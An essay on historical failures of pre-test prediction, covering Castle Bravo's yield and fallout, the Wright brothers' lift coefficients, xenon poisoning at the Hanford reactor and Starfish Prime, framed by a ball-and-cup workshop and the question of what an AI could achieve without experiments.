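# When calculation before testing failed in nuclear and aerospace engineering, and what the record says about AI that can reason but not experiment

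## What goes into a prediction made before the test

A prediction before the test is a statement of how engineers expect a device to perform, made before anyone has run the complete device. Engineers make such predictions routinely, and errors in them usually matter little because a prototype soon exposes them. But in nuclear and aerospace engineering, the first run of a bomb, reactor, rocket or aircraft can be ruinously expensive or dangerous, so the builders have had to rely heavily on calculation. In many cases they also published their predictions and results, so we can see where the calculations went wrong.

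That history bears on how far an AI could get on a new technology using only thought, existing records and computer simulation, with no new physical measurements. This is the AI's reasoning-only capability. If it is large, a sufficiently able AI might produce a working new machine without any visible period of trial and error. If it is small, the speed of laboratories and test sites will limit progress, however fast the AI thinks.

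### Nuclear and aerospace terms

All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, but the number of neutrons can differ, and each variant is called an isotope. Isotopes of the same element can behave quite differently in a reactor. *What is a Chain Reaction?*, a primer from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of uranium, in which a rare isotope undergoes most of the fission in reactor fuel, while the most common one cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

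In fission, a heavy nucleus splits into two smaller ones and releases energy and some neutrons. When those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, the process is called a chain reaction. In fusion, two light nuclei, typically forms of hydrogen, join into a heavier one and release energy. Fusion happens only at extreme temperatures and pressures and, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Understanding the Difference Between Nuclear Fission and Fusion Technologies*, involves no chain reaction. The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, given as the equivalent weight of TNT. A kiloton corresponds to 1,000 tons of TNT and a megaton to a million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*. Predicted yields can be badly off. The American test Castle Bravo reached 15 megatons in 1954, when its designers had predicted 6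 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

The basic quantities for an aircraft are lift, the force of the air at right angles to the motion, and drag, the force of the air against the motion. NASA's *What is Drag?* explains that only the relative speed of the air and the aircraft matters, so a wind tunnel, which blows air past a stationary model, can stand in for flight. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form along the surface and add another kind of drag, which low-speed measurements do not show.

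A simulation code is a computer program that solves approximate equations for how a device behaves. *One byte at a time* (Gibson, 2025), an article in the magazine of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes how physicists build one. They first write a model, which is a set of equations for the physical processes. Then they replace the continuous equations with values at separate points and moments, which a computer can work through one after another. The output, called a simulation, can reveal unforeseen consequences of the equations, but it cannot show the effects of a process that the programmers left out.

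### The four parts and how each one breaks

A prediction made before a test depends on measured data, the effects the engineers chose to include, a method of solution, and an assumption about the conditions in which the device will work. Each of these can fail in its own way.

Missing data means that a number the calculation needs is unmeasured, wrong, or assumed not to matter. An omitted effect is a process that matters but is not in the calculation at all. With unsolved equations, engineers know the governing laws but cannot compute them accurately enough, as with turbulent flow. Unreproduced conditions are conditions of real use that the tests behind the calculation did not match. These categories overlap slightly. A reaction that physicists considered but dismissed as too weak to matter could count as missing data or as an omitted effect, depending on whether one blames the dismissal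 or the reaction's absence from the calculation.

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) gives a simple example. The task is to predict how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, when the only available tower is 60 metres high. The example assumes that the strength of gravity is known only to lie between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. Drops from 10 to 50 metres narrow that range, and a drop from 60 metres then serves as a check, which the model passes. Gravity is the measured input. The equation can be solved exactly, so the method of solution adds no error. But the model leaves out air friction, which is harmless for a bowling ball at these speeds but would matter for a basketball. Because drag rises with speed, its effect would also be smallest in the short drops.

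A prediction for 55 metres would be an interpolation because it lies inside the tested range, the conditions already covered by measurements, while the prediction for 100 metres lies outside that range and is an extrapolation. Even in this simple example, the committee conceded, it is hard to quantify formally how confident one should be in the prediction for 100 metres. Real devices are harder to predict because they depend on so many quantities that almost any new problem falls outside the region that past observations enclose, so the designer of a new machine can rarely stay entirely inside the tested range.

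The committee also distinguished verification, which means checking whether the code solves its equations correctly, from validation, which means checking whether the equations describe the world. An agent confined to a computer can do verification, given enough care and computing time, but validation requires measurements from some source. More computing alone can therefore fix only one of the four kinds of failure, unsolved equations.

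Engineers have a standard scheme similar to this one. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, sorted the sources of uncertainty into model inputs, numerical approximation and the form of the model, which correspond roughly to missing data, unsolved equations and omitted effects. They had no separate category for unreproduced conditions, but they warned that some uncertainties are especially hard to spot, such as those that come from wrong assumptions about the environment, damage or misuse, or from having to predict how a whole system will behave using data on its subsystems.

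### The ball and cup workshop

A small workshop exercise illustrates these parts. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes the exercise, which johnswentworth had run several times over the previous year. A metal ball rolls down a toy-car track, shoots off the end and drops to the floor. Participants must say where to put a cup so that the ball lands in it. They may measure whatever they like and try parts of the run, but they get only one full run. The post, published on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, presents the exercise as a metaphor for building powerful AI with no second chance.

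The post tells the story through two characters, and the organiser described the first of them, Alison, as roughly the median participant. She uses the conservation of energy. Let h₁ be the height that the ball loses on the ramp, h₂ the height from the end of the ramp to the floor, m the mass of the ball and g the acceleration due to gravity. If all the energy of the descent turns into forward motion, then

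m g h₁ = ½ m v², so v = √(2 g h₁).

The mass cancels, and Alison gets an exit speed v of 3.4 metres per second. The ball leaves horizontally, so it takes as long to reach the floor as a ball dropped from rest, which is t = √(2 h₂ / g). The landing distance is speed times time:

d = v t = 2 √(h₁ h₂) = 0.8 metres.

Before her run, Alison remembers that a rolling ball also spins, and that the spin takes energy. A commenter under the post worked out that a solid ball rolling without slipping holds 2/7 of its kinetic energy, about 29%, in rotation. That leaves 5/7 for forward motion, so the speed is multiplied by √(5/7), or about 0.85. With her numbers, the exit speed becomes 2.9 metres per second and the landing distance about 0.68 metres. Accounting for the spin moves the cup by 12 centimetres, which is more than the width of most cups.

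Alison makes the correction, but her prediction is still wrong. Her equation assumes a rigid ramp, but the plastic toy track bends as the ball passes, which can absorb energy that would otherwise have gone into speed. How much it absorbs depends on the stiffness of the plastic and where the track is supported, and textbook ramp problems cover neither. Alison had asked to see someone poke the ramp, and she saw it flex. She left the flexing out because the calculation looked too hard for a workshop of about an hour, which meant treating her guess about what the puzzle's author intended as evidence about the physics.

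It is not certain that the bending was the main culprit. johnswentworth and Lorell wrote that they did not know, and one commenter argued that an elastic track would give most of the energy back. Another participant, who succeeded without any video, did the standard calculation with rolling included and then allowed for a loss of 10 to 15% because that felt right. If this was a loss of energy, it would shorten Alison's 0.68 metres by some 3.5 to 5 centimetres, which is about the scale on which a ball hits or misses a cup. (The organiser also warned that the post alters some details to avoid spoiling the exercise, so her figures illustrate the method and may not match the real ramp.)

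The second character, Robert, first films the ball in free fall. The frames match the textbook formula, so he trusts it for the flight. Next he films the ball rolling down the ramp, with someone stopping it at the bottom. He calculates its speed by multiplying the distance it covers between two frames by the frame rate. He puts this speed into d = v √(2 h₂ / g), repeats the filming to see whether the speed is consistent, adds a last half-inch by instinct, and gets the ball into the cup, though it knocks the cup over.

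The measurement helps because the ramp affects the landing point only through the velocity at its end. Bending, friction, spin and slipping all affect that velocity, so once Robert has measured it, he doesn't need a theory of any of them. The same hint was in Alison's own equations, which use the ramp only to find v.

The organiser estimated that 5 to 15% of participants succeeded, about half of them by luck. One participant did the simplest possible calculation and mistakenly dropped a factor of 2, an error that happened to suit that day's ramp. About half of those who estimated the speed from video succeeded, but there were only about four of them, and the organiser was quoting from memory. Two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 93%. People who think of filming the ball may also be better at the rest of the task. One group measured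 the speed but missed after averaging it with the speed from the energy calculation, as a compromise between two members.

The ball lands in the same spot every time, so the misses came from the predictions and the placing of the cup. The source of an error affects how to read a probability of failure. The National Research Council contrasted two imaginary stocks of weapons, each with a 10% chance of failure per weapon. In one, a manufacturing fault spoils one weapon in ten at random. In the other, there is a 10% chance that the underlying science is wrong, in which case none of the weapons work. Alison's mistake is like the second case, because a hundred balls rolled down the same ramp would all miss her cup.

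### No measurements, component tests and full trials

Several readers objected that Robert's method was hardly a prediction. The rules allowed participants to roll the ball and stop it at the bottom, but discouraged anything too close to a full run, later clarified as more than about half. Many readers took this to exclude a complete descent of the ramp. One reader, Zvi, thought the measurement bypassed the hard part of the problem. Another, Thane Ruthenis, compared it to letting an AI grow dangerously capable and cutting the power just before it acts. Raemon, who had selected the post for the site's readers, wrote in a later review that the solution "feels kinda cheating" and reported that the organiser thought the task much harder without it. Other readers replied that an intelligent solver ought to get around the hard part of a problem.

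The reply is fair as advice on solving problems. But if the objection is right, the workshop loses most of its value as evidence about reasoning without experiment, because the most successful method was to run the difficult half of the device and measure the result. The same ambiguity led commenters to talk about different situations when they discussed whether an AI could get advanced nanotechnology right at the first attempt. 1a3orn took the exercise as a metaphor for why it probably could not. Ruthenis answered that some people had succeeded by a method that can be worked out in advance, so the feat is hard but possible. A third commenter noted that Robert had used a good deal of new data.

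In the strictest case, an agent can make no new measurements, but it may read everything on record, including other people's measurements, and simulate as much as it likes. Nobody at the workshop was this restricted, since even the Alisons could measure the heights and poke the track.

Robert could run component tests but not a full trial. A component test is a physical test of one part, or of one quantity the calculation needs, without running the complete device. Such tests range from weighing the ball to stopping it at the very edge of the ramp, and Raemon proposed scoring participants by how little of the track they used, which would at least make these differences visible. How much component tests can reveal depends on how the parts of the device interact. The ramp affects the ball's flight only through the velocity at which the ball leaves it. In an aircraft, the air bends the wing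 and the bent wing changes the airflow, so the aircraft can still have problems in flight even if separate tests of the wing's strength and of the airflow around a stiff model both go well.

A full trial is the first run of the complete device under the conditions it was built for. One example is the explosion in New Mexico in July 1945, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) gives its purpose as proving that the weapon would work as designed. After a full trial, the next prediction can start from the result. Gibson reports that the simulation codes at Los Alamos draw on more than 1,000 full-scale American tests from before the 1992 moratorium and on present-day laboratory experiments. An agent that ran such a code today would perform no experiment of its own, but its answers would still depend on those tests.

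## Missing data: Castle Bravo and the Wright brothers' glider

### Castle Bravo's yield

The Castle Bravo device exploded on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield of 15 megatons remains the largest of any American test. The designers at Los Alamos had expected 6 to 7 megatons by the laboratory's own account, but other published accounts give 5 or 6. The yield was therefore between 2.1 and 3 times the prediction. Martin and Rowland (1982) wrote in *Castle Series, 1954*, an official history, that the yield was "much greater than expected".

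The published explanation for Castle Bravo's unexpectedly large yield is that the designers assumed lithium-7, an isotope in the device, would add little to the explosion, but it contributed heavily. They had treated a number the calculation needed as if it were close to zero. The physicists who calculated between 1942 and 1946 whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had instead deliberately assumed the worst about reactions nobody had measured.

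The designers had not ruled out 15 megatons, however. *Castle Bravo*, an official retrospective (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), describes a radiotelegram of 18 February 1954 that gave both a most probable and a maximum yield. The scientists running the test had asked for the maximum, which was high enough to include the actual yield. In the telegram, it is described as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations".

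The organisers protected people against the maximum estimated yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had gone further in December 1953 and told his staff to position aircraft and personnel on the assumption that the yield might exceed 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths. The blast damaged a camp on the far side of the lagoon, where a short circuit started a fire that destroyed many of the instruments. The best estimate was badly wrong, but the range was still good enough to act on. This does not mean anyone had foreseen the reason for the high yield.

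### The other five forecasts

Bravo was the first of six tests in the Castle series. The table below gives the forecast and measured yields in megatons. The measured yields are from Martin and Rowland, and the forecasts are the figures that unofficial histories usually give.

| Test (1954) | Original forecast | Measured yield | Measured ÷ original | Revised forecast | Measured ÷ revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
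| Bravo, 1 March | 6 | 15 | 2.5 | none | none |
| Romeo, 27 March | 4 | 11 | 2.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Koon, 7 April | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Union, 26 April | 3–4 | 6.9 | 1.7–2.3 | 5–10 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Yankee, 5 May | 8 (another device) | 13.5 | not comparable | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Nectar, 14 May | 1.8 | 1.69 | 0.94 | 1–3 | 0.6–1.7 |

Yankee's original forecast can't be compared with its yield because the organisers cancelled the planned device and fired a different one under the same name. Of the other five original forecasts, three were too low by factors of 1.7 to 2.8, Nectar's was nearly right, and Koon's was nine times too high.

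Errors that arise separately in each forecast tend to cancel over a series, because some devices yield more than predicted and others less, but an error shared by all the forecasts remains. If the ratio of measured to predicted yield for each device is c × e, where c is common to all the devices and e is specific to one, averaging over more devices smooths out e but leaves c unchanged. Six forecasts that contain the same mistake are therefore hardly better evidence than one, so their agreement means little. The National Research Council's hypothetical stock of weapons, in which either all of them work or none do, is an extreme case. The run of high yields in the Castle series fits a shared mistake, although the ratios alone cannot show how much of each high yield lithium-7 explains.

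The sharing also helps, because one full trial can correct several forecasts at once. Martin and Rowland list changes to the predicted yields among Bravo's effects on the rest of the series. The forecasters doubled their figure for Romeo and raised the range for Union. (The schedule with the revised figures dates from mid-April, after Romeo and Koon, but its figures for those two shots don't match the measured yields, so they were presumably forecasts made before the shots.) Romeo and Yankee still exceeded their new figures, but only by a factor of about 1.4, and Union fell within its range.

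The revision made Koon's forecast worse. The forecasters raised it from 1 megaton to 1.5, and the device produced 0.11. Koon failed for a separate reason that the lesson of Bravo did not cover. A blanket increase would also have made Nectar's forecast worse, since the original was good. The forecasters mainly widened Nectar's range, which was a sensible response to learning that the calculations were less reliable than they had thought. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, Koon's failure made clear that another device awaiting its test would not work as intended, and the organisers cancelled that test.

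### The fallout forecast

Joint Task Force 7, the military and civilian organisation that ran the test series, also had to predict where the radioactive debris would fall. That prediction failed separately from the yield calculation, and the main reason goes back to Mike, a test at the neighbouring atoll of Enewetak in November 1952.

Mike's yield was 10.4 megatons, close to the 10 its designers had expected. Nobody knew what the fallout from so large an explosion would be like, so the organisers moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. Survey teams later found no contamination above the natural background on the atoll, but they could account for only about 5% of the debris.

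The favoured explanation was that the rest had gone into the stratosphere, which begins about 18 km up in the tropics. Below that level, warm air keeps rising through colder air and mixing with it. In the stratosphere, temperature increases with height, which suppresses the mixing, so fine dust can stay there for a long time. After Krakatoa erupted in 1883, a dust cloud circled the earth at least twice at such heights. If a bomb's debris did the same, most of its radioactivity would decay or disperse before it reached the ground.

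Castle's planners inferred from the missing debris that fallout was unlikely to threaten distant islands. Budgets were also tight, so they decided to avoid evacuating the inhabited atolls if they could. But the missing debris was weak evidence. Mike's surveyors had relied on aircraft, islands and ships, and scientists did not systematically sample the open ocean for fallout until the Yankee test in 1954, so some of Mike's debris may have fallen into the sea undetected.

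The task force took precautions in case the stratosphere did not hold all the debris. It kept the rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from the inhabited islands, although one of its weather officers had proposed giving that rule less weight. It also added three safety margins to the forecast. It counted 12 hours of fallout where earlier experience suggested 6, and it included particles down to 70 micrometres across where the usual limit was 100, which doubled the danger area. It widened that area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

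However, the forecasters applied all three margins to a model in which the dangerous debris started in a column 24 km wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere, 18 km up. They assumed that particles fall at about 1.5 km per hour, so anything from above the column would take at least 18 ÷ 1.5 = 12 hours to reach the ground. They expected it to be thinly spread and much less radioactive by then. Kunkle and Ristvet write that fallout from the stratosphere therefore seemed "more of an academic than a safety problem".

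Bravo's cloud rose to more than 35 km in five minutes and flattened out over the base of the stratosphere. After ten minutes it was 120 km across. The fireball had carried up pulverised coral, and scientists later found grains up to half a millimetre across at Rongelap, an inhabited atoll some 180 km to the east. Grains that large fall quickly. Fallout reached Rongelap about five and a half hours after the explosion. A fall from 18 km in that time averages more than 3 km per hour, twice the assumed rate. In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet favour, about 90% of the fallout came from the wide head of the cloud, which the forecasters had left out, and 10% came from its stem.

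### How the task force lost the cloud

Bravo exploded at 06:45. The first measurement to contradict the forecast came from an automatic radiation gauge on Rongerik, an atoll that lay beyond Rongelap and had an American weather station. The gauge's pen went off the top of the scale at 14:50, and the news reached the command ship at about 16:00. The men on Rongerik had not been trained to use the gauge, and gauges of this type had often broken down.

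Meanwhile, a cloud-tracking aircraft had reported clean air when the officers believed it was near Rongerik, and had found the heaviest contamination about where the forecast had put it. Because the aircraft's report agreed with the forecast, the officers believed it and doubted the gauge. But the gauge was right. The aircraft had stayed too long in a holding pattern and then changed its route, and it never went near Rongerik. Crews did not include their positions in radio messages, so the command ship had estimated the aircraft's position from the planned route and the elapsed time.

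That evening the command ordered night flights to measure the radiation on the islands, but procedural errors held up the messages in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours. A survey flight confirmed dangerous levels at Rongelap in the early afternoon of 2 March. By then a radiation officer who had flown to Rongerik had begun evacuating the 28 servicemen there on his own initiative.

The destroyer *Philip* began evacuating the people of Rongelap at about 07:30 on 3 March, two days after the explosion. Another destroyer, the *Renshaw*, evacuated the more distant atoll of Utirik on 4 March. For the people who had stayed on Rongelap Island, Kunkle and Ristvet give an estimated dose of 130 roentgens (a unit of exposure to gamma rays and X-rays), and Martin and Rowland give 175. The task force's normal limit for its own personnel was 3.9 roentgens in 13 weeks. Over the following weeks, many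 of the Rongelap people developed skin burns and lost hair.

### Yield, winds or method

On 31 March 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted. Martin and Rowland later emphasised the high yield and winds that spread the debris over a much larger area than anyone had anticipated. Kunkle and Ristvet put most of the blame on the forecasting method.

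Their case about the winds is strong. At the altitudes that mattered, the wind differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, in the unlucky direction but within the normal error of such forecasts. At the midnight briefing before the test, the officers had discussed weak lower winds that blew towards Rongelap. Particles at those heights would soon sink into the trade winds and drift back towards Bikini, and photographs show the lower part of the cloud hanging over the test site.

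Kunkle and Ristvet compare Bravo with Union, whose yield of 6.9 megatons was close to what Bravo's designers had expected. Union's cloud still rose to about 29 km and was 72 km wide after ten minutes. They conclude that Bravo would have contaminated Rongelap even at its predicted yield.

The doses in their own table make this harder to judge. Someone who stayed on Rongelap throughout the series would have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo and only 3.4 from Union, so a wide cloud does not always bring a dangerous dose. But the dose from Yankee was 1.7 roentgens, roughly a hundredth of Bravo's, although Bravo's yield was only 11% larger, so most of that difference must come from something other than yield. The winds varied from test to test, and both Union and Yankee exploded on barges in the lagoon, where there was less solid material to throw up than on Bravo's coral reef. Kunkle and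 Ristvet are probably right that the high yield was not the main cause, but it is less clear how badly a 6-megaton Bravo would have hit Rongelap.

Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the device, and the retrospective often defends the task force. But Kunkle and Ristvet also criticise it, arguing that by 21:00 on the day of the test, the command had enough information to see that Rongerik and Rongelap would need evacuation.

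Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the claim that a simpler forecast would have given warning. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer who studied fallout, wrote afterwards that anyone who had scaled up the results of a small Nevada test would have seen the danger and not fired Bravo. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that a naval laboratory had scaled up those results months before Bravo, and that its map showed the inhabited atolls well clear of the hazard. The laboratory was extrapolating from a 1.1-kiloton explosion on dry desert soil to one more than 13,000 times as large on wet coral. After Bravo, the task force began treating the source of the radiation from large explosions as an area instead of a point.

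### The Wrights' lift data

The Wright brothers made a similar mistake with much less serious consequences. In the summer of 1901 they took a new glider, whose wings they had sized using published data, to Kill Devil Hills in North Carolina. They flew it as a kite and measured its pull, and the lift was only about a third of what they had calculated.

The formula they used was

L = k S V² C.

Here L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet and V is the airspeed in miles per hour. The coefficient k gives the force of the wind on a flat plate that faces it squarely. C is the lift coefficient, the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on such a plate of the same area. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

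The brothers took their value for k, 0.005, from John Smeaton, an English engineer who had published it in 1759 in work on windmills and waterwheels. They took their values for C from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer who had measured the forces on his own wing shape.

Smeaton's value was too high. The Wrights later arrived at about 0.0033. To see what difference this makes, take the 1901 glider's wing area of about 290 square feet, a wind of 20 miles per hour and, for illustration, a lift coefficient of 0.5. With Smeaton's number, the formula gives

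L = 0.005 × 290 × 20² × 0.5 = 290 pounds,

which is enough to carry the glider and its pilot, who together weighed about 240 pounds. With the corrected number, the lift is only 191 pounds and they stay on the ground. Since lift grows with the square of the speed, the wind needed to carry them rises from about 18 to 22 miles per hour.

But this correction explains only part of the shortfall, because it reduces the expected lift to 66% of the original figure and the measured lift was nearer 33%. The remaining factor of about two had to come from C or from errors in the measurements. Lilienthal's table, which the brothers at first suspected was wrong, was reasonably good for the wing he had tested. Their wing had a different curve and was much stubbier, with a length only about three times its distance from front to back.

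A flight could not easily reveal any of this. It showed that the lift was too low, but the lift depends on k and C multiplied together, so an error in either one looks the same. The brothers needed a component test, and in the autumn of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel in their bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio. It was a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end. Inside, a balance made from scrap metal compared the lift on a miniature wing with the force on flat plates in the same stream of air. For equal areas, the ratio of the two forces is

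(k S V² C) ÷ (k S V²) = C.

Smeaton's coefficient cancels, and so does the speed of the air. The Wrights could therefore measure C accurately without knowing k, and without an accurate wind gauge. They tested dozens of miniature wings in this way. They could then find k by putting a reliable value of C into the measurements from the full-size glider:

k = L ÷ (S V² C).

The brothers also learned from the tests that long, narrow wings would work better. Their 1902 glider had only slightly more wing area than the old one, but its wings were more than six times as long as they were wide. It flew about as well as they expected from the new figures.

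### Which gaps were visible beforehand

Smeaton's coefficient was the easiest of these errors to catch, since a careful reader could have found it in a library. Samuel Langley, an American astronomer who also experimented with flight, had published measurements in 1891 that put the value between 0.003 and 0.004. The Wrights knew the number was in dispute but used 0.005, as Lilienthal had.

Nobody, however, had measured the lift coefficient for a wing like the Wright brothers'. They could have learned from reading that the number was missing, since Lilienthal's table applied to only one shape of wing, but they needed the wind tunnel to find its value.

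The planners also knew about the gap in their fallout forecast. They knew that 95% of Mike's debris was unaccounted for, and Kunkle and Ristvet write that nobody knew how much of Bravo's would stay in the stratosphere. An early clue came in July 1953, when Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported that some fallout might have come from its stratospheric head. The planners knew of this possibility, but their assumption about how fast particles fall made it look harmless.

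The gap in the lithium-7 data was probably the hardest to notice, because the designers had set the isotope's contribution close to zero and the calculation looked complete. To find the problem, someone would have had to check whether each neglected contribution was based on a measurement.

An AI with only existing records and a computer could have done that kind of checking in all four cases. It might well have replaced Smeaton's number with a better one that was already in print. For the wing and the fallout, it could have identified what needed measuring, but it would have had to work with a wide range of values until someone did the measurement. Sometimes a wide range is enough, as when Ogle kept the aircraft at a safe distance from Bravo by allowing for a yield above 15 megatons, without needing to know about lithium-7.

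## Effects that were left out of the calculation

The designers of Castle Bravo had considered lithium-7, but other calculations left out an important effect entirely. In such cases, engineers can check every input and every line of arithmetic and still get the wrong answer. This happened with an early reactor, with fast aircraft and with an airliner, and something close to it happened when the United States exploded a nuclear weapon in space.

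### Xenon in the Hanford reactor

The B reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was the world's first full-scale plutonium production reactor. DuPont, a chemical company, built it during the Second World War using physics worked out by a group in Chicago. A reactor runs only if each generation of fissions causes at least as many in the next. Physicists call the ratio between successive generations k. The power rises when k is above 1, and the reaction dies out when k is below 1.

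At Hanford the surplus over 1 was only about 2%, according to Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked on the design, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*. Anything in the reactor that absorbed neutrons without splitting, such as the cooling water, reduced that surplus.

Operators started the reactor around midnight on 26 September 1944. According to the museum's *The Control Room*, the power rose smoothly and then began to drop. The operators pulled out the control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the power kept falling, and by the next evening the reactor had stopped. Some hours later it began to recover by itself.

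In the museum's *John Wheeler’s Interview (1965)*, Wheeler, the leading physicist on the site, described the rival explanations: water leaking into the graphite, boron from the river water coating the tubes, or nitrogen from the air collecting in the graphite's pores. He reasoned instead from the reactor's recovery that if the absorber disappeared within hours, it was probably radioactive and decaying. And since the reactor had run well for hours before the trouble began, a harmless parent substance had probably built up first and then decayed into the absorber.

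He borrowed a chart of radioactive materials and looked for a parent and a product with suitable lifetimes. Babcock remembered three candidate pairs, and three small teams calculated how the reactor would have behaved with each. The pair that fitted was iodine-135 and xenon-135. Enrico Fermi, who had led the construction of the first reactor in Chicago, used their lifetimes to calculate where the control rods should have been hour by hour, and his curve matched the readings.

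Between 6 and 7 of every 100 fissions lead to iodine-135, which absorbs few neutrons. Half of it decays within 6.6 hours into xenon-135, which absorbs slow neutrons more strongly than any other known nucleus. A xenon-135 nucleus then either captures a neutron and becomes an isotope that absorbs very few, or decays, with a half-life of about 9 hours. As the reactor runs, iodine and then xenon build up, and k falls below 1. Once the reaction has stopped, no new iodine forms, the xenon eventually decays, and k rises above 1 again.

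In steady running, xenon forms as fast as it disappears. Let y be the number of xenon nuclei formed per fission, λ the rate at which a xenon nucleus decays, and r the rate at which it captures neutrons. The number of neutrons lost to xenon per fission is then

y × r ÷ (λ + r).

The capture rate r grows with the reactor's power. At low power, nearly all the xenon decays before it can absorb a neutron, so the loss is tiny and a small reactor gives little sign of the problem. At high power, the loss approaches y but cannot exceed it. With y at about 0.065 and about 2.4 neutrons released per fission, xenon can absorb at most about 2.7% of the neutrons, which is more than the whole surplus that Babcock described.

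Wheeler had long worried about this kind of effect. His job included looking for what he called "the bugs under the table", and he had written many memoranda about fission products that might absorb neutrons. A nucleus's cross-section, measured in barns, is the effective target area it presents to neutrons. By Babcock's account, Wheeler calculated that no single fission product would matter unless its cross-section exceeded about 150,000 barns. The largest then known was about 50,000, so there seemed to be a wide margin. Xenon-135 turned out to have a cross-section of about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the previous record.

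Wheeler and Babcock also tried to settle the question by measurement. They visited the smaller reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and asked its operators whether they had seen signs of an absorber building up. But the operators had not calibrated their instruments to follow the reactor closely as it started up and shut down, so the visitors learned nothing. Babcock had the authority to insist on better measurements but decided against it because he needed the operators' goodwill. Four decades later, he still did not know whether he had been right.

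### DuPont's spare tubes

The physicists' design had 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont built the reactor with room for 2,004. Loading the extra tubes raised k enough to offset the xenon's neutron absorption. Hanford discharged its first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945, according to the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*.

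The participants disagreed about who deserved credit for the extra tubes. Wheeler credited George Graves, DuPont's assistant technical director on the project, whose colleagues had written a comic poem about his demands for "stuff to spare". In the museum's *George Graves's Interview*, Graves called some of the story "mythology". He said the Chicago group had itself asked for some of the extra tubes, and that he and his superior, Crawford Greenewalt, had insisted on keeping a further 10% in reserve. *Notes on Hanford reactor start-up*, a letter in Physics Today, credits another DuPont man, Worthington, with a reserve of one third.

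The size of the reserve mattered because the reactor needed most of it. According to the letter, steady operation took around 1,950 tubes, which would have used about 450 of the 504 extra ones. A 10% reserve would have raised the original 1,500 tubes to only 1,650.

Babcock argued for the change to DuPont's manufacturing managers on a Saturday afternoon, when the reactor's shielding was nearly ready to ship. He mostly talked about ordinary construction matters. Instruments needed extra holes, the safety rods had become larger, and the aluminium tubes were coming out slightly heavier than planned. Each of these left fewer neutrons to spare. He compared a surplus of neutrons to money in the bank, which the operators could spend on whatever came up. The change delayed the shipment by about a week.

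His case did not depend on anybody identifying xenon, because every unwanted neutron absorber lowers k and more fuel raises it. Robert's speed measurement in the ball and cup workshop had the same advantage. A design margin can replace a correct prediction when all the possible problems reduce the same quantity and the builder can easily increase it.

Wheeler's worries probably still affected the size of the margin. Norman Hilberry, a physicist in the Chicago leadership, said in an interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Wheeler had failed to anticipate the actual poison, but that his constant concern had made DuPont so conservative. DuPont was also already in the habit of building in extra capacity. Another Hanford veteran in the museum's collection recalled that the company would put enough steel for four storeys into a two-storey building because it expected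 someone to want more floors eventually. Some of the scientists had complained that DuPont's caution was excessive.

What would have happened without the extra tubes is less clear. Wheeler thought building another reactor would have taken months. Babcock expected the existing one to have run at reduced power, perhaps 100 or 200 megawatts instead of 250, and he would have disputed any figure below 50. The formula supports his general point, because the loss to xenon shrinks as the power falls. The margin may therefore have saved several months of production, but the project might have succeeded without it.

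### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb about 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific. In Hawaii, well over 1,000 km away, hundreds of streetlights went out and telephones failed. The American Physical Society attributes the blackouts to the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, a burst of electric and magnetic fields that drives currents through long conductors such as power lines. Make Tech Easier's *In 1962 the US detonated a 1.4 megaton nuclear bomb* cites an Oak Ridge report that reached the same conclusion from how quickly the pulse rose and how the streetlight circuits ran.

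The explosion also released vast numbers of fast electrons, many of which stayed trapped in the earth's magnetic field and formed an artificial radiation belt. The test damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to APS, and seven failed within months. The damaged satellites included Ariel-1, a British satellite, and Telstar 1, the first to relay live television, which was launched the day after the explosion.

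Scientists had expected both effects in some form. The pulse was far larger than predicted, according to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*, and National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* describes the belt as stronger and longer lasting than forecast. Scientists expected the trapping because the physicist Nicholas Christofilos had proposed it in the 1950s, and the United States had tested his idea with the Argus explosions over the South Atlantic in 1958. Military Wiki's *Starfish Prime* also credits him with predicting some of the artificial auroras seen in 1962. None of these accounts gives the forecasts as numbers, so it is hard to judge how far off the forecasts were.

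Starfish Prime is therefore only partly a case of an omitted effect. The forecasters included the right processes but got their sizes wrong, so their error was closer to one of missing data. The engineers who built the satellites, however, had to design for the natural radiation in space, and most of their calculations presumably left out an artificial belt created by a nuclear explosion.

A margin like Hanford's would not have helped the satellites much, because the explosion raised the number of electrons in the inner natural belt by several orders of magnitude and a third more protection would have made little difference. The xenon loss had a limit, and a moderately larger reactor could make up for it, but a satellite's dose kept growing for as long as it flew through the belt. The satellites' owners also could not weigh the cost of a margin against the risk, because other people decided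 whether to run the test.
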